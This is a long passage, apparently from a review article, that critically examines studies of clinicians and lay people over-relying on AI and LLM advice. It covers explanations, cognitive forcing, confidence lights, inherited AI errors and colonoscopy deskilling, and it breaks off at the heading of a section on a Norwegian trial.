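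In the biography experiment, explanations reduced overreliance in easy cases but not in the hardest ones. In the maze experiments, a marked path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. These results are compatible because a task can be hard to do but easy to check. If the marked path crosses a wall, people can see the mistake however large the maze is. The biography explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, and someone who doesn't know which profession fits a biography may still not know after seeing them.

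A mark on a mammogram is easy for a doctor to check, but a written diagnosis often isn't. Paying doctors more to check a diagnosis, or reminding them to, won't help much if they can't recognise an error. An AI may also be wrong more often in these cases, as CORA was on questions that dermatologists found hard.

### What changes with repeated use

A doctor who has checked 50 recommendations and found them all correct has good reason to check the next one less carefully. But she can only count the errors she notices. If the AI is wrong 12% of the time and she catches half of its errors, it will seem to her to be wrong 6% of the time. In the example at the start of this section, that is enough to make her stop checking when she should continue.

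In 2023, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether overreliance on AI grows with use (*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*). They suspected that the long series of tasks in many experiments tires people out and so makes overreliance look more common than it would be in real work. Forty-seven people each classified 50 biographies with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group did all 50 in a single session, and the other did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. About half of each group also saw highlighted words as explanations. Every set of five contained exactly one wrong recommendation, so the researchers could track overreliance throughout the experiment.

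In the single session, people accepted about 45% of wrong recommendations at the start and about 13 percentage points more by the end. Their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. People who worked in short sessions with explanations showed the same rise in overreliance, but among those who worked in short sessions without explanations, it fell by about four percentage points.

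Each group had only about a dozen people, so both this exception and the rise in the other groups could be due to chance. The statistical tests treated a group's results at different points in the series as independent, although they came from the same people. People could also have worked faster because of practice, rather than because they checked less carefully.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was "unclear" whether the rise came from the design of such experiments or from a more basic problem with AI recommendations. People might come to trust an AI more over time however they use it. The short sessions may also have failed to prevent fatigue, since some participants complained about how many there were. In their 2025 position paper, Zhang and Reicherts made a stronger claim, treating the rise in short sessions as a sign that end-to-end recommendations make it hard for people to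 stay engaged. They didn't mention the group that showed a fall instead.

### Making people think before they accept advice

If people skip checks to save effort, a designer can require some of that effort before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of this approach, called cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely evaluate each recommendation and instead act on a general view of how good the AI is. This might explain how pilots can shut down an engine after one warning despite knowing that one warning isn't enough.

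In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared straight away. One of these designs also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the design.

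| How often people picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time when they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Wrong advice cut the share of correct answers from 49% to 8%, and cognitive forcing raised it again by 19 percentage points. Overreliance on the whole task, which included choosing the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

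Cognitive forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. With forcing, people followed bad advice less often, but they also seem to have used good advice less, and good advice was three times as common. No forcing design was significantly better than the others.

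Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Across all the designs with AI, the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose a tool by doctors' preferences might well pick the wrong one. Zhang notes that users in other experiments also disliked cognitive forcing.

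Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among people who scored high and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. The evidence for that is weak, because when the AI was wrong, correct answers rose nearly as much among low scorers (17 percentage points) as among high scorers (21). The high scorers were also the group that liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

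Overall accuracy results were no better in the later experiments with veterinary radiologists and on face matching. Gajos and Mamykina expected people who answered first to learn from the AI's explanation, but these participants did not. The researchers suggest that deciding first may make people think harder about what they already know and trust their own judgement more, without making them pay more attention to the AI's information. That would reduce overreliance when people know the answer, but wouldn't help much in difficult cases.

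Cognitive forcing also takes time in every case, including the many in which the AI is right. If the doctor in the opening example had to check all 100 recommendations from the AI with the 4% error rate, she would spend 300 minutes to catch two mistakes, worth 120 minutes to her in total. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. If a hospital could identify 20 cases that contained three of the four mistakes, checking those would take her 60 minutes and catch an average of 1.5 mistakes, worth 90 minutes to her. The AI's confidence might help identify these cases, but Zhang warns that AI systems are often wrong with high confidence.

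## What explanations and written arguments do to checking

The usual argument for adding explanations to AI advice is that they can help experts catch mistakes much faster. A doctor who sees only the words "start antibiotics" has to accept the recommendation or work through the case again. If the tool also shows that its main reason is a high white blood cell count, and she knows that the patient takes steroids, which can raise the count without any infection, she can discount the recommendation within seconds.

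Explanations might also make people trust advice more even when the reasons are poor, because advice that comes with reasons seems better thought out. The two effects are easiest to tell apart when the advice is wrong. People who see explanations should accept wrong advice less often if the explanations help them find errors, but should accept both right and wrong advice more often if the explanations merely persuade them.

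Fok argues that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer easily, as the marked path did in the maze experiments. Most AI explanations instead list or highlight the features that most influenced the prediction. This describes how the AI reached its answer but isn't evidence that the answer is right. The highlighted features reassure a doctor if they are the ones she expects, and if they aren't, she may find it easier to explain the difference away than to reconsider.

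Fok lists 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 include only three such successes, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. However, Fok classified the explanations after the results were known, and the five successes came from mazes, trivia and other question answering. The only clinical task on the list, choosing a treatment for sepsis, was one of the failures.

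Results with clinicians are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The review counted anything meant to clarify the AI's output as an explanation, so it combined explanations that make an error easy to see with others that don't.

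### Heatmaps that gave the AI's flaw away

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of a flawed AI on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of sudden respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI.

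Without the AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have recovered about two of the 11 points lost because of the biased AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped somewhat more or not at all.

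In one respect this was an easy test, because the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). A clinician who understood this could have ignored the AI and been no worse off than without it. But she first had to realise that a highlighted bone meant the AI was using the patient's age and not the state of the lungs. She also couldn't tell from the highlight whether this patient had pneumonia.

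### Three formats for an LLM's answer

An LLM can give its reasons in words and refer to particular facts of the case, which a doctor should find easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 had no AI, and the others saw answers from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

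- The standard output (24 radiologists) gave one diagnosis, with little or no explanation beyond a restatement of the case.
- The differential diagnosis (30 radiologists) listed five possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely, with a short justification for each.
- The chain of thought (23 radiologists) gave one diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, step by step.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the control group (95% confidence interval) |
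|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first diagnosis listed | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain of thought also beat the standard output by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct an LLM's errors. But their figures on how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis don't fit that conclusion well.

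| How often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25% | 63% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, which they adopted about as often as with the standard output. Mistakes in the reasoning also seemed to have little effect on whether they adopted correct diagnoses. They adopted 94% of those with flawed reasoning and 91% of those with sound reasoning. They may have recognised the correct diagnoses themselves and ignored the reasoning, or they may not have read it closely.

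The chain-of-thought group also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when prompted to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the standard output. One more correct case can raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five points, which would be most of the 7.2-point difference. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was right, the chain of thought still did better than the standard output (p = 0.016). But they found no significant advantage among cases that GPT-4 had got right in every format or wrong in every format, where radiologists were right 94% of the time with the chain of thought and 90% with the standard output. That comparison is stricter, but it leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

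When the AI's first diagnosis was wrong, physicians did worst with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so physicians don't think of diagnoses that are missing from it. Layton and colleagues, by contrast, had proposed something similar to a list to help pilots keep other possibilities in mind. The comparison isn't quite fair to the list, however. Its first entry was wrong in seven cases, whereas the chain of thought was wrong in four, and the wrong diagnosis may have been especially tempting in the additional cases.

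All three groups with AI did worse than GPT-4 alone, so a format that simply persuaded radiologists to follow the advice more often would have raised their accuracy on these cases.

### Written reasons and sources

Other studies suggest that an LLM's written reasons can persuade people without helping them check its advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. In these experiments, LLM explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

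*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined reasons separately from sources, which people can check for themselves. The participants were lay people answering questions with an LLM's help. The table shows how often they were right when the LLM was wrong.

| | No sources | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21.8% | 31.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 23.1% |

Sources helped people avoid the LLM's mistakes, while explanations made them worse at it, and each effect held whether or not the other aid was shown. This fits Fok's theory, since a source can show that an answer is wrong, whereas an LLM's explanation usually argues for the answer it has given. When the LLM was right, however, sources alone were less effective at getting people to rely on it.

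Sources protect people only if they read them critically. In the CORA study, physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when they thought a citation supported it. Many people worry that LLMs are more persuasive than older tools because they write fluently. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Physicians who can consult a chatbot

In these experiments the advice appeared automatically, whereas physicians who use a chatbot decide whether to consult it and what to ask. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial of chatbot use, run in late 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't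 know which physicians had used it scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

Access to GPT-4 made little difference to scores. The median was 76% with it and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the same cases themselves, its median score was 92%.

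If the physicians had copied GPT-4's answers, they should have scored much higher, so overreliance doesn't explain this result. They may have rejected good advice or never seen it. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully developed prompt, while the physicians wrote their own questions. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence of how physicians respond when an LLM is wrong.

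*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reported a very different result from a similar trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, who were first trained to use LLMs. Physicians with access to an LLM scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. The LLM alone still did better than the physicians who used it.

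Both groups had received the training, so the trial measured only the effect of access to the LLM. The physicians in Pakistan who worked without an LLM also scored far lower than American physicians who did the same, which left much more room for improvement. How physicians work with an LLM may matter too, and Everett and colleagues later tested different workflows in a trial.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues then tested what happens when some of the advice is wrong, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025 preprint, since published). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. The researchers left the recommendations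 unchanged for 22 physicians. For the other 22, they inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

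About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average loss of 14 points includes three cases where the advice was sound. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three flawed cases was probably about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. But the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so we can't tell how many physicians gave up a correct idea and how many missed out on help. The second number could be large. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, access to an LLM added 27.5 points. If it added about as much here, losing that help on three cases would account for nearly all of the 28-point loss, though the two trials may have differed too much for this comparison to be reliable.

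The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training can still do much worse when an LLM's advice contains errors. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the problem.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often physicians make the same mistakes as an AI when they can't see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the assistant's suggestions were available to the researchers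 but hidden from the doctors.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first diagnosis was right 57% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the doctors were not allowed to look anything up. At least one of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the assistant.

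The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations:

| Assistant's suggestions | Consultations with a wrong suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 51 | 29 (57%) |
| Hidden | 47 | 19 (40%) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestions made the same mistakes in 57% of these consultations, compared with 40% when the suggestions were hidden. Without that comparison, the assistant would have seemed responsible for the full 57%. The patient's story probably pointed both the doctor and the assistant towards the same wrong diagnosis. Seeing the suggestion may have added about 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8, so this is only a possible sign of overreliance.

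The assistant also seemed to help most in hard cases and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy was 7.7 points lower with it. A real drop would be worrying, because doctors would be giving up answers they could easily have found alone, but this one may come from how the researchers measured difficulty. They judged how easy a case was by how well doctors did on it without the assistant, and on average only three doctors saw each case that way. Some cases will have counted as easy because those few doctors happened to get them right, so we would expect the doctors with the assistant to do worse on the easy cases even if it had no effect. The same problem exaggerates the benefit in hard cases.

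Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant, so doctors weren't using it to finish sooner. They rated its usefulness 4.4 out of 5.

Physicians in real clinics may not adopt an LLM's text as readily as these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which consultations had involved PreA and did little better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. But this test could easily miss a few changed diagnoses among many notes, and if the chatbot is usually right, overreliance would produce only a few wrong diagnoses.

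### Accepting advice without trusting it

Even someone who doubts a recommendation may accept it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) studied this in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, with 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated how much they trusted it, and then learned whether it was right.

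Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected about 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680), including 26 cases in which time ran out before the participant recorded a decision.

When the advice was wrong, trust fell and so did acceptance, from about 84% to 50%, but neither fell far enough. Participants could express uncertainty with a trust rating in the middle of the scale, but they could not partly accept a recommendation. If many of them were unsure about a wrong recommendation, we would expect about half to accept it, so the 50% acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that people noticed a problem and went along with it anyway. The trust rating was also partly a measure of intended behaviour, because one of its three questions asked how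 likely participants were to act on the recommendation.

Participants made the right choice in 66% of cases. They would have scored 48% by accepting all the advice and 52% by rejecting all of it, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their trust ratings differed less between right and wrong advice in cases they found difficult. This finding is exploratory, but it fits the idea that people can't check advice well when they don't know enough about the case.

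Most of the participants were nurses, whose work doesn't usually include making a diagnosis alone, and nobody verified their qualifications. They also never gave their own diagnosis, so some of the 374 acceptances will have been mistakes they would have made without the AI. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often clinicians accept wrong advice at work. But it suggests that a hospital can't assume staff who report low trust in bad recommendations will reject them.

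### A traffic light for recommendations

If people have doubts but don't act on them, a clear warning might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a "nudge", which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel and, below it, a confidence score and a coloured light for each recommendation.

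The score was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different model families. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the trial's registry record, which gives the rules for the colours:

| Colour | Average confidence of the three LLMs |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

For example, suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%. If the three LLMs rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 60%, the average is about 82% and the light is red. If the third rating is 85% instead, the average is 90% and the light is orange.

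Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could be very small (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the nudge may undo about half of that loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. The physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, so it isn't clear whether the light, the general accuracy figure or the combination helped them.

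A warning like this saves effort by showing physicians which recommendations to check. It doesn't make checking them easier, and it works only if the light is usually right. The trial was probably an easy test for the light, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and the three LLMs would have been unlikely to make those mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, for instance because a disease is rare or the patient's symptoms are misleading, the other LLMs may well make it too. All three might then express high confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and the light would be green.

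Suppose an LLM gives 12 wrong recommendations in 100 cases, and physicians accept half of the wrong ones when they see no light. With the light, they accept 20% of wrong recommendations marked red and 80% of those marked green. For simplicity, the table leaves out orange.

| Wrong recommendations marked green | Errors that physicians accept |
|---|---|
| No light | 6.0 |
| 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| 3 of 12 | 4.2 |
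| 6 of 12 | 6.0 |
| 9 of 12 | 7.8 |

With these numbers, the light reduces accepted errors as long as it marks fewer than half of the wrong recommendations green. But even when it helps overall, it makes physicians more likely to accept the errors it misses. If it marks three wrong recommendations green, physicians accept an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 1.5 without a light. A red light on a correct recommendation may also lead physicians to reject good advice.

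An experiment outside medicine suggests that people find agreement between AI assessments reassuring even when it doesn't make the AI more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 members of the public judged the prices of used cars with an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw the AI's separate assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants still followed the AI more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. If physicians responded to the traffic light in the same way, a green light would increase their reliance on the AI more than a red light would reduce it.

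Some evidence from medicine supports this too. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians made better diagnoses when they could see how certain the AI was, but did worse when the AI was highly certain. In another study in their review, clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing figures on its performance. Seeing ChatGPT's test accuracy could likewise increase physicians' trust in it, and they may expect similar accuracy with their own patients even if those patients are much harder to diagnose than the test cases.

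*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* proposes showing an AI's separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. In a traffic-light display, this would mean showing the red light but not the green one. Physicians might still learn to treat the absence of a red light as a sign that nothing is wrong, as some mammogram readers seem to have done when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

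## What stays with the expert after the advice is gone

A doctor who has used an AI for a year may have to work without it, for instance because the system fails or she moves to another hospital. If she then does badly, there are at least three possible reasons, and each takes different evidence to establish:

- She may never have learned the task, because the AI did the hard part while she was training. To show this, researchers would have to compare her with trainees who practised without AI, and test everyone without it.
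- She may have taken over the AI's mistakes. She should then go wrong on the same kinds of case as the AI did, and more often than doctors who never used it.
- She may have lost a skill she once had. Showing this takes a test from before the AI arrived, a later test without it, and a group of doctors who worked without AI over the same period. Another test some months after the AI has gone would show whether the loss lasts.

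An overall score can't distinguish a trainee whose detection rate never rose above 25% from an expert whose rate has fallen from 30% to 25%.

The evidence on missed learning comes mostly from lay people, such as those in the nutrition experiments who learned nothing extra from an AI's recommendations and explanations. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that workers usually learn something when they ask each other for help, so an AI that replaces a colleague may also remove a source of training. They cite research in which people who had this kind of AI help became too confident that they could do similar tasks in future, and people that confident would be unlikely to notice that they had missed anything.

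### Believing the AI against the evidence

Doctors usually learn how their patients fare, which should correct a false belief they got from an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

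The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
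|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Part of the mistake in the first experiment is understandable, because acting on the labels made them look correct. Physicians gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover and about 14 of the others. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and the "high sensitivity" group contained only about three untreated patients. Leaving more of them untreated would have been informative, but doctors are reluctant to withhold treatment.

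That explanation fails for the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. Physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "high sensitivity" patients. They also thought the drug worked fairly well for everyone, though it had no effect. The AI may have contributed little to that belief, since people tend to credit a treatment when they use it often and most patients get better anyway. The experiment had no group without labels for comparison.

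Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI worked, so they may have assumed that it had been validated on far more than 60 patients. The labels stayed on the screen, and physicians gave their ratings immediately afterwards. The experiments therefore show that feedback can fail to correct a belief while the AI's advice is still available, but they don't show whether the belief lasts after the advice is removed.

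### Repeating the AI's mistakes without the AI

An earlier set of experiments did take the AI away. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed students and online participants images of tissue made of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, mostly dark cells meant the patient had a disease and mostly light cells meant the patient was healthy. For the other half, the rule was reversed. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 images, but was wrong every time an image had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

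The table shows how often people misclassified those 40/60 images in the two experiments that had a second phase.

| Experiment | Order | Errors in phase 1 | Errors in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after it was switched off, even though the rule was easy and people who never had the AI rarely got the same images wrong. Practising without the AI first did not protect participants once it was introduced, and neither did noticing that it made mistakes, as about 81% of participants in the third experiment did.

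One explanation is that people were slow to start looking carefully again. Another is that they had learned a slightly different rule from the AI. Their answers to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions didn't cover and the AI had never classified, support the second explanation. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI sorted these images in the direction of its error 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who hadn't.

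The participants were not clinicians, they never found out which of their answers were right, and phase 2 followed within minutes. There is also some evidence from clinicians. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions, apparently because they had guessed its criteria. This learning is useful if the AI's criteria are good, but people who pick up a system's habits without noticing can't easily keep only the good ones.

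Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning would help. They used the same task with 175 students in the first experiment and with 198 and 243 online participants in the next two. Some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the later experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table again covers only images that the AI always got wrong.

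| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups always made fewer errors on average, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Among the students, the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. The result is clearest in the second experiment, where the warned group made fewer errors across both phases. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while people had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group differed significantly from people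 who had never had the AI and the warned group did not. But testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and that difference was not significant.

In the first two experiments, the warning also had no clear effect on how people sorted the ambiguous half-and-half images. Students who weren't given an accuracy figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the actual 17%. They still adopted its mistake more than the others did, and apparently didn't know which cases it got wrong.

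### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

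| Period | AI on? | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients of the same age and sex. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of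 patients. A comparison group of centres that faced the same suspension but didn't adopt AI would have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of the suspension.

Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. Yet the endoscopists in Poland found adenomas in a smaller share of patients when they used AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists could have become less careful in general, with AI making up for only part of the decline.

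The adenoma detection rate fell much further for the five female endoscopists, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than for the 14 men, from 25.2% to the same 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them seen by the women. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Unusually high rates tend to drop back even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for the pattern across centres.

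Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. It would be surprising if people with decades of practice lost a skill in three months while still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That change in effort might reverse quickly. The study also lacked data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap.

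If the effect is real, it would make the trials that found AI useful harder to interpret. In the later Polish data, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, which would look like a benefit to anyone who didn't know that the same endoscopists had previously reached 28.4% alone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit in this way. Zhou replies that we would first need to know whether the endoscopists working without AI in those trials had been using it at other times.

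### The Norwegian trial

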